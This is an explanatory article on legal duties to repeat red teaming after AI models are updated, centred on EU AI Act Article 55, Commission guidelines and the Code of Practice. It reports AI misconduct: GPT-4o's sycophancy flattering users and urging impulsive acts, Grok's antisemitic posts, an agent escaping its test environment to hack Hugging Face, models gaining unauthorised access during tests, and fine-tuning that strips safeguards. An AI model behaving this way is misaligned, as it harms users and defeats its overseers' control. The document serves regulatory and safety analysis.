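# Legal duties to repeat adversarial testing after a deployed AI model is modified

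## How a released model changes, and what it means to test it again

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is an attempt to make an AI model behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards. Developers of the most capable models usually do this before release. But the model on the market six months later is often different, because developers keep retraining it, rewriting its instructions, connecting it to new tools and adjusting its filters. Any of these changes can make the earlier results out of date. The laws that deal with this problem include AI statutes and rules for medical devices, banks and cars, and they differ widely in when a developer must test again and how thoroughly.

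Much of the law depends on the distinction between a model and a system. A model is the trained program. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. A system is a model combined with the components that make it usable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A developer can change a system substantially without changing the weights.

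### Release tests and repeat tests

Adversarial testing is one kind of model evaluation, which is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Adversarial testers instead study a particular system, guess where it might fail, write inputs to provoke the failure, and change their approach if that does not work. Jailbreaking is a typical exercise, in which the tester words a request so that the model answers a question it would otherwise refuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this freedom to adapt helps testers find worst-case behaviour, but researchers have questioned whether the results are reproducible. The outcome depends on the testers, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools, so a team that finds no failures has not shown that the risk is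 low.

Poor reproducibility is a more serious problem in a repeat test than in a release test. Before release, the developer has to decide only whether the model is safe enough to put on the market. After a change, the useful information is which attacks work now that failed before. If the second team is smaller or has fewer days, a fall in successful attacks may be due to those limits rather than to the change in the model.

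Testers can reduce the problem by holding part of the exercise constant. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends trying each update on a regression set, which stays the same from version to version, and on a fresh set of requests unlike the earlier ones. It also defines a simple measure of drift between one version and the next, the probability that a request leads to a different type of outcome after the update. Testers can estimate it from the regression set:

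$$\text{drift} \approx \frac{k}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of requests in the set and *k* is the number for which the two versions differ in the type of outcome, such as answering, abstaining, passing the matter to a human or authorising an action. If 30 of 1,000 requests end differently after an update, the drift is 0.03. This does not by itself show harm, since the developer may have wanted a new refusal, but the comparison identifies 30 requests that someone should read. It misses cases where both versions answer but only the new answer is dangerous, so *RADE* pairs it with scoring of the content.

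*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update calls for revisiting only the parts of an evaluation whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged components often carry over, but claims about the model's outputs need new evidence once the tested version has changed materially. How much to repeat should depend on the stakes, how opaque the change is and how broad a claim the test has to support. This advice is sensible for engineers but awkward for legislators, because the developer usually knows best which parts a change has affected and also pays for the tests.

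A repeat test can be worth running even when the developer has changed nothing, because attackers keep inventing new methods. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update, reported that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. They saw a need for continual testing because attacks and defences keep changing. Testing at scheduled intervals can therefore be as reasonable as testing after an update.

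### Seven kinds of change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts post-release changes by whether they occur in the model itself, in the surrounding system, or at the surface. At the surface, for example, a company's chatbot and its programming interface (API) may behave differently under the same model name. Seven changes matter most for the law.

| Change | What happens | Effect on the weights |
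|---|---|---|
| Further training | The developer trains the released model on new data or new feedback | They change |
| New system prompt | The developer rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation | None |
| Altered safety filters | The developer replaces or retunes the separate programs that block harmful requests and answers | None |
| New tools | The developer connects the model to web search, code execution or other software | None |
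| More computation per answer | The developer lets the model reason for longer before it replies | None |
| Compression | The developer stores the weights at lower numerical precision, or trains a smaller model to imitate the larger one | They change, or a new model replaces the old |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | The customer trains its own copy on its own data | The copy's weights change and the original's do not |

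Changes that don't alter a model's weights can still have large effects. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the company blamed an outdated instruction accidentally added to the system prompt, not the underlying model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) dates the faulty update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July.

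A milder case involved Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, in spring 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the product's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze during long periods of thinking. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt to make answers shorter. Users complained for six weeks that quality had fallen. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes were responsible and that the model's weights had stayed the same. Anthropic wrote that at first neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problem.

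In that case the model had less computation. More computation can increase a model's capabilities, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. A developer who raises a released model's reasoning budget may increase a dangerous capability along with the useful ones. Fine-tuning is less predictable. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after being trained to write insecure code. A customer who fine-tunes a model for one narrow purpose could similarly weaken behaviour that nobody thinks to re-test.

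For these reasons, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating an update in the full configuration the developer will deploy, including stored memory, tool policies and workflows. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has done this. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Six documented substantial re-evaluation for major releases, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the version behind the API was the version in the safety report. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. These findings concern public disclosure, so a company could be testing more than it discloses.

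### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one failed update to GPT-4o in unusual detail. At the time, GPT-4o was a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024, each with new post-training. It rolled out the next one on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the updated model was flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

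This fault is called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge its answers, so that the answers look better without being better. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the fault to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check.

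OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each candidate model, worried about its tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy either. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the checks. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called wrong.

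Neither account of this update mentions red teaming, which OpenAI reserved for frontier models and risky new product features. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. Red teaming might not have helped, since the model flattered ordinary users who were not trying to attack it. A legal duty to repeat the existing tests would not have helped either, because none of them tested for flattery.

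Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even where the evidence was only qualitative. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. The Sunday-night fix, a change to the system prompt, was itself a modification of a released product, so a rule requiring a full assessment before every modification would have kept the worse version in service for longer.

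### Six questions and four kinds of rule

Rules on repeat testing differ in six respects, and the same questions bring out the differences in each of them:

1. Who owes the duty? It may fall on the original developer, on a customer that fine-tunes the model, or on a company that builds a product around it. The EU keeps its heaviest duties for the providers of the most capable models, which it identifies in part by a threshold of training computation.
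2. What triggers it? The trigger may be an update, a fixed date, an incident or new evidence about the risk.
3. How deep must the test be? An automated benchmark run takes far less effort than weeks of attacks by outside experts, and a rule that requires only an "assessment" may require no attacks at all.
4. Must the test come before the changed version reaches users, or may it follow?
5. What must the developer file, and does it go to a regulator, to the public or into the company's own records?
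6. What is the penalty for failing to do it?

The hardest part of a retesting duty is deciding which changes should trigger it. Abraham and Bucknall observe that governance frameworks rely on terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" but rarely tie them to a measurable change in behaviour. They propose three triggers with different consequences. A marked shift in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. Smaller drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter would require a logged disclosure. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and they concede that a developer could tune a model to the reference tests while its behaviour drifts elsewhere. The scheme also imposes a practical burden, since someone must measure every update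 to know which duty applies.

A binding law applies whether or not a developer agrees to it, and a developer that breaks it can face a fine or an order from a regulator. A voluntary code binds only its signatories, but it can give them a recognised way to show that they comply with a binding law. The EU has both. Its AI Act is binding, and its voluntary Code of Practice fills in details that the Act leaves vague. According to an interpretation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show that it does so in some other way.

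Official guidance explains how an authority interprets the law. Courts may disagree with that interpretation, but a company that ignores it takes a risk. For example, the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models include an indicative computing threshold for modifications. Abraham and Bucknall say this threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and does not address many changes to the system around the model.

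A company's own policy is the weakest of the four, because the company can usually rewrite it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to re-evaluate deployed models before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". It gives the policy a zero for evaluation frequency because the developer didn't specify how much time or additional training would trigger a new evaluation. Read literally, the promise might not cover an update like the one in April 2025, which changed GPT-4o's manner more than its abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that AI companies kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. A company's policy gains legal weight where a statute requires the company to follow what it has published, as California's now does.

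## EU AI Act, Article 55: a continuing duty and who owes it

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The Act classes it as a model with systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even if it has no office there.

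Capabilities are hard to compare, so the Act presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it cannot rely on good safeguards, because the Commission considers that the risk remains and the provider must keep mitigating it. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, as might happen after an update that makes the model more capable. The Commission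 can also designate a model below the threshold.

### What the text requires

According to *Article 55* in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial online edition of the Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties. Point (a) of the first paragraph requires it to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Point (b) requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, placing on the market or use. The other two points concern serious incidents and cybersecurity. Neither (a) nor (b) sets a date, an interval or a triggering event for repeating the adversarial testing.

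The recitals in the Act's preamble, which courts use to interpret the articles but which create no duties of their own, say more about timing. *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, calls for the necessary evaluations of a model, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". These include adversarial testing by internal or independent external testers, as appropriate. The recital adds that providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks", for example through risk-management policies, monitoring after release and measures throughout the model's lifecycle.

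There is a good case that these words require providers to repeat the tests. Article 55 applies to any provider of such a model, and a company remains the provider after release. Point (b) covers risks from use, many of which appear only once the public has the model. The words "in particular" in the recital imply that evaluations should take place at other times too. The state of the art changes over time, so a set of attacks from 2025 may no longer reflect it. Article 53 also requires the provider to keep its technical documentation up to date, including its evaluation results, and results from before a retraining describe an earlier version of the model.

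A provider could respond that after release it may assess risk by means other than adversarial testing, such as studying incident reports, watching for misuse and running automated benchmarks. The drafters set a two-week limit for notifying the Commission, so they could have set a deadline for repeat tests but did not. The recital mentions adversarial testing in its sentence on evaluations before release, but not among the examples in its separate sentence on continuous assessment. The provider could add that companies should know in advance what a law with heavy fines requires of them.

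A reading between these positions is more convincing. The provider must keep assessing risk, and must include adversarial testing whenever it could not assess the risk properly without it. If a developer retrains a model in a way that may alter its refusals, it can hardly judge the danger of misuse without attacking the new version. If it changes only the tone of the model's greetings, existing results may be enough. On this reading, the provider first judges whether each change requires new testing, and the Commission can dispute that judgement afterwards.

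### One model through every update

The European Commission addresses model updates in paragraphs 22 to 24 of its guidelines. It observes that developers now make models from other models by distilling them into smaller ones, quantising them to a lower precision, or merging the weights of several versions, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. The Commission therefore interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities from a mass of data. Any later development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle.

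An update therefore doesn't create a new model or restart the duty to assess, which never stopped. The European Commission says that providers must continuously assess and mitigate systemic risk for each model throughout its lifecycle. It adds that this "may involve" ongoing measures together with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". This is the closest the guidelines come to a timetable for repeat tests, and they don't specify the length of an interval or define a key decision. Releasing a major update is probably a key decision, but a late-night correction to a system prompt, like the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o in April 2025, may not be.

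Under the Commission's approach, a model is placed on the market for the first time only once, and later versions come under the looser duty of continuous assessment. If every update were a new model, the recital's call for tests before a model is first placed on the market would apply to each one. But the Commission's approach also prevents a provider from calling an update a separate small model and counting only the extra training towards the threshold.

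A model can also enter the class after its release. The European Commission expects a provider whose model starts below the threshold to track computation throughout the model's lifecycle. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10²⁴ FLOP, releases it, and later adds 3×10²⁴ FLOP of further training. The total is 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption applies, and so does Article 55. The expectation that providers track the whole lifecycle suggests that the Commission would count the later training, though a provider might object that recital 111 of the Act refers to computation used "prior to deployment". Computation spent on red teaming does not count toward the threshold.

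It is less clear whether a distilled model counts as the same model as its parent. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, which suggests that the smaller version may share the lifecycle of the larger one. Yet a provider estimating the computation used for a distilled model may leave out the computation used to train the parent. If the distilled model counted as a separate model, it could fall below 10²⁵ FLOP even though much of its capability came from a model far above that threshold.

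Changes that leave the weights alone do not create a new model either. When a provider builds its own model into its own product, the duties for the model continue to apply alongside any duties for the product, as the European Commission notes, citing recital 97. A new tool or a different system prompt changes how people can use the model, and point (b) of Article 55 covers risks from use. The guidelines do not discuss such changes individually, so the provider has to decide whether its last round of adversarial testing is still sufficient.

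These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. It has also promised to review them when experience, technology or court rulings require it, and it may amend or withdraw them.

There is no clear sign so far that the guidelines have been revised. In May 2026 the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), was still dated 18 July 2025 and listed no later version. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably an error, since the day and month match the original. However, Mayer Brown also reports that a regulation amending the Act, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", became applicable on 27 July 2026. The 2025 guidelines interpret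 the Act as it stood before that.

### When a customer becomes a provider

The same-model rule covers changes by the provider and by anyone acting on its behalf. Under the guidelines, any other company that changes a model is a downstream modifier. According to Recital 97, a modification can turn one model into a new one, but the Act has no test for when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's position is that a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission cites the Blue Guide, the EU's general guidance on product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

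To make this workable, the Commission adds an "indicative criterion", which compares the training computation of the modification with that of the original model:

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

For a model that took 3×10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold is therefore 10²⁵ FLOP. A customer that fine-tunes it with 10²³ FLOP has used about 0.3% of the original compute, or a hundredth of the threshold. Developers don't always disclose how much compute the original training took. If the modifier cannot be expected to know this figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission instead uses a threshold of one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it uses one third of 10²³ FLOP, because 10²³ is roughly where it begins to regard a model as general-purpose.

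| Original model | Training computation (FLOP) | Modifier becomes a provider above (FLOP) | Size of a 10²³ FLOP fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 3×10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 1% of the line |
| With systemic risk | 10²⁶ | 3.3×10²⁵ | 0.3% of the line |
| With systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3×10²⁴ | 3% of the line |
| Other general-purpose model | Unknown | 3.3×10²² | Three times the line |

Some of the results are odd. A company that uses 5×10²⁴ FLOP to modify the model in the first row stays well below the threshold if it knows the model's original training compute, but becomes a provider if it can neither learn nor estimate that figure. A company modifying a 10²⁶ FLOP model can use 3×10²⁵ FLOP without owing any duty under Article 55, although that is three times the amount at which a model trained from scratch is presumed to pose systemic risk.

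The total also depends on which computation the modifier counts. If the modifier generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission expects it to count the computation used to generate all 100. Estimates may be off by up to 30%. The Commission does not address whether successive modifications add up. A company that fine-tunes a model four times, each time with a tenth of the original computation, uses more than a third of that computation in total but not in any single round.

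It is not always obvious who has modified a model. Many customers never hold the weights. They upload examples through the developer's API, and the developer's machines train a copy. The European Commission says in a footnote that who counts as the modifier depends on the case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, the change falls within the lifecycle of its own model, and its continuing duty covers the customer's version. The footnote does not state this conclusion, but it matters a great deal for models that developers keep on their own servers.

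A modifier below the threshold has no duties under Article 55. Above it, the modifier's duties depend on whether the original model had systemic risk. If it did not, the modifier must document its modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it used, and it may need a representative in the EU. If the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, give its estimate of the computation and explain how it arrived at that estimate. It must also meet all the Article 55 duties, including adversarial testing.

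The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes the duty sound lighter by stating that anyone who significantly modifies a model must document only the changes and the new training data. In the guidelines, that limit applies to the documentation required by Article 53, and the passage on systemic risk contains no similar limit. Such a limit would be hard to apply to red teaming in any case, because testers attack the whole model.

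The European Commission justifies the shift of responsibility by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. By the same reasoning, though the guidelines do not say so, the original provider should often be able to foresee small modifications, and its own assessment should cover what ordinary fine-tuning can do to the model. That would put the duty on the company best able to carry it out, but it would still not oblige anyone to test the particular copy that a customer has fine-tuned.

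### Cheap fine-tuning and the one-third rule

By 2025 and 2026, researchers had good evidence that even a small modification, such as fine-tuning on little data at little cost, can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. Bengio and colleagues describe one example, in which models were trained on insecure code.

A rough calculation shows how far such fine-tuning lies below the line. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter (each of the numbers that make up the weights) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens, takes 3×10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a customer fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or three million tokens:

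$$6 \times (2\times10^{11}) \times (3\times10^{6}) = 3.6\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The threshold for this model is 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three million times higher. Even if a customer repeated the exercise every day for a century, the total compute would still be far below that threshold.

Removing the safeguards from a model with systemic risk could significantly change that risk, which is the Commission's underlying test, while using a tiny fraction of the computation in its criterion. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, and their safeguards may be the main obstacle between a user and a dangerous ability. Weakening safeguards is different from adding capabilities, so a model that knows little about making weapons remains of little use to an attacker after it stops refusing.

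Under the guidelines, the European Commission could try to treat someone who makes a small but dangerous modification as a provider, because the criterion is only indicative and the Commission says that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. The FAQ leaves less room for this. In it, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one third of the original computation. A company that relied on that sentence would have a fair complaint if the Commission later fined it over a minor fine-tune.

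The European Commission chose training computation as its measure because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one figure that companies can estimate, though it concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning data takes more computation on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed number would treat the two unequally. It also expects a modification that meets the threshold to involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. The Commission accepts that few modifiers may meet the criterion today and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". It adds in the FAQ that the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

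The last of these reasons is a good one, because many small companies fine-tune models and few of them could run state-of-the-art adversarial tests. Still, the reasons justify the threshold better for documentation and copyright than for safety testing. The amount of new data affects what a company should document, but it is a poor guide to whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. A short test of refusals before and after fine-tuning would track that risk more closely, but companies would have to run it on every fine-tune, which is the burden the Commission wanted to avoid. The Commission says it will keep looking for other ways to measure generality and capabilities, especially ones that smaller companies can use.

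### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them, through its AI Office, only since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, it can demand information, evaluate a model itself, request measures ranging from extra safeguards to a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate matters for updates because the Commission can test the version currently on the market and need not rely on the provider's reports about it.

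The Code of Practice sets its own triggers for re-assessment. The European Commission will focus on whether companies that commit to the Code keep to it, and may reduce a fine because of their commitments. Other companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission expects to need more detail from them, including about modifications during a model's lifecycle. It also accepts that outside testing is a young industry with inconsistent methods, and plans to take this into account.

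The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers. The questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

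Two incidents that summer have shaped enforcement since. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that both companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and had sent them requests. Virkkunen said on 14 October, without naming the companies, that the Office's requests addressed security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

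It is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin reports that lawyers see the research exemption as an obstacle to coverage. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

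The dispute matters for repeat tests because a developer normally tests an update before releasing it. Under the Commission's broad reading of "model", the update is part of a model already on the market, so the exemption should not apply. If the Court of Justice instead treated the update as a separate model, the developer could argue that its tests were research on an unreleased product and so fell outside the Act.

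In November the Commission put further questions to both companies. According to a Rapporteur report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about risk assessment implies that a provider should revisit its earlier assessment after a serious incident, which fits the reading of Article 55 as a continuing duty. But a request for information does not establish a breach, and we cannot tell from the question how much new testing the Commission would accept as enough.

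The answers will come from the companies themselves. In an open letter, which Uuk also summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and reported computation. Information can also come from companies that build products on a model, which can lodge complaints against its provider. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for these companies, along with tools for complaints and whistleblowers. A company that notices the model refusing harmful requests less reliably after an update could use that channel.

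According to the European Commission's guidelines and FAQ, providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, though both texts predate the amendment of July 2026. The guidelines apply this transition period to a model throughout its lifecycle. Updating a 2024 model such as GPT-4o in 2026 would therefore not bring the deadline forward, because the Commission treats the updated version as the same model.

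## The EU Code of Practice: which updates require a new full assessment

Article 55 requires providers to keep assessing systemic risk but sets no dates for new tests. The Code of Practice fills much of this gap for the companies that sign it. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. One of its three chapters covers models with systemic risk, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it in full online. Signatories commit to a full risk assessment before releasing a model, quicker checks throughout its life, and another full assessment when their reasons for considering it safe no longer hold.

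CSET describes a presumption of compliance, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A signatory that applied every measure but missed an obvious danger could therefore be in breach of Article 55.

### Quick checks between full assessments

Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess systemic risk continuously. This includes running lighter-touch evaluations at "trigger points" that each company chooses. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, computation per answer, or affordances (what the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as using tools). For example, a company could promise to run its automated tests every three months and whenever it adds a tool.

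Under Measure 1.1, the company must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework, the written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it. But the Code sets no minimum number of trigger points, and lighter-touch evaluations do not have to meet the quality standards for a full assessment. A company may fully automate these evaluations and leave out adversarial testing. If a result is worrying, the company should investigate further or start a full assessment.

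Signatories must also monitor the model after release. Measure 3.5 suggests collecting user feedback, paying rewards for reported faults, searching forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing logs while protecting privacy. A company that puts the model into its own product must monitor it there too, which should help the company notice the effects of a new system prompt or filter. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office presented this kind of usage analysis to signatories on 17 July 2026, to complement pre-release tests.

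As part of this monitoring, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally cannot delay the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. An outside evaluator may therefore discover before the company does that an update has weakened a safeguard.

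Measure 1.3 adds a yearly review of the safety framework, not the model. The company checks whether its procedures are adequate and whether it has followed them. It must do the review earlier if it has reason to think the procedures no longer work, for example because its safeguards have become much less effective. It could finish this review without running a new test on any model.

### The justification and what undermines it

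Before release, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires the report to explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a company might argue that its model lacks the knowledge to help someone build a weapon, which could stop being true after further training. If the company instead argues that safeguards prevent a knowledgeable model from helping, weakening a filter could undermine that justification.

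Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment in the same circumstances. The Future of Life Institute's edition gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the signatory listed in its Model Report has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through further post-training, additional tools or more computation per answer.
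3. People's use of the model, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
4. A serious incident or near miss has occurred, involving this model or a similar one.
5. Outside developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, for example because evaluation methods have improved a great deal or the old tests no longer predict behaviour in the real world.

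This list settles some of what the Commission's guidelines leave open by including new tools and extra computation, neither of which alters the model's weights. It omits system prompts, safety filters and compression, but the listed grounds are only examples, and a change to any of these three could undermine a justification that relied on it.

The Code's wording leaves it unclear whether the second ground, a material change in capabilities, requires a full assessment by itself or only if the change affects the justification. If an update made a model much better at translating poetry and at nothing else, the stricter reading would require a full assessment. That seems pointless, and under one of the Code's recitals, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, so the looser reading is more sensible in a case like this. Still, the Code gives material change as an example of a reason for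 concern, so a company that makes such a change and does not reassess should be able to explain why the change doesn't matter.

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which came before the Code, is a harder case. It clearly changed the model's propensities, but the justification concerns systemic risks. Every signatory must consider four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Flattery of individual users fits none of them neatly. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code mentions risks to public mental health as an example of what to consider. The update would probably have required a full assessment only if OpenAI had already identified such a risk.

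The deadline depends on who caused the change. If the signatory deliberately changes the model in a way that calls for an updated report, it must finish the full assessment and the report before making the change available on the market. In other cases, it should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for the update. This distinction is fair because a company controls when it updates its model but not when a stranger publishes an attack. The Code sets no maximum for a reasonable time. However, Measure 4.2 limits the delay by requiring a company that no longer considers the risks acceptable to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

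An emergency fix, such as OpenAI's Sunday-night change to GPT-4o's system prompt, does not normally have to wait for a new full assessment, because a change that makes a model safer does not weaken the case that it is safe.

### The six-monthly report and its exceptions

A full assessment can also fall due by date. If a model is among a signatory's most capable models on the market, the company must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months. Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment for this report too, so the company cannot simply put a new date on the old one. Any one of three exceptions removes the duty:

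- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk that the company has identified.

The exception for unchanged models doesn't contain the word "materially". Read literally, it excludes a model whose tendencies have shifted even slightly, so a company that retrains its flagship model every few weeks would rarely qualify. But the exception does cover a model that has stayed the same while attackers have improved. Whether that model gets a new full assessment depends on the company recognising that an outside development has undermined its earlier results.

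The exception for a coming release is practical because a company has little reason to write a long report on a model it is about to surpass. Once the successor is out, however, the older model may no longer be among the company's most capable, and it can stay in use for years without another scheduled report. The company must still reassess the older model when its justification no longer holds.

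### What the repeat test must include

A full risk assessment has four steps. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. Appendix 3 sets the standard for the tests, which is the same for a repeat assessment as for the original.

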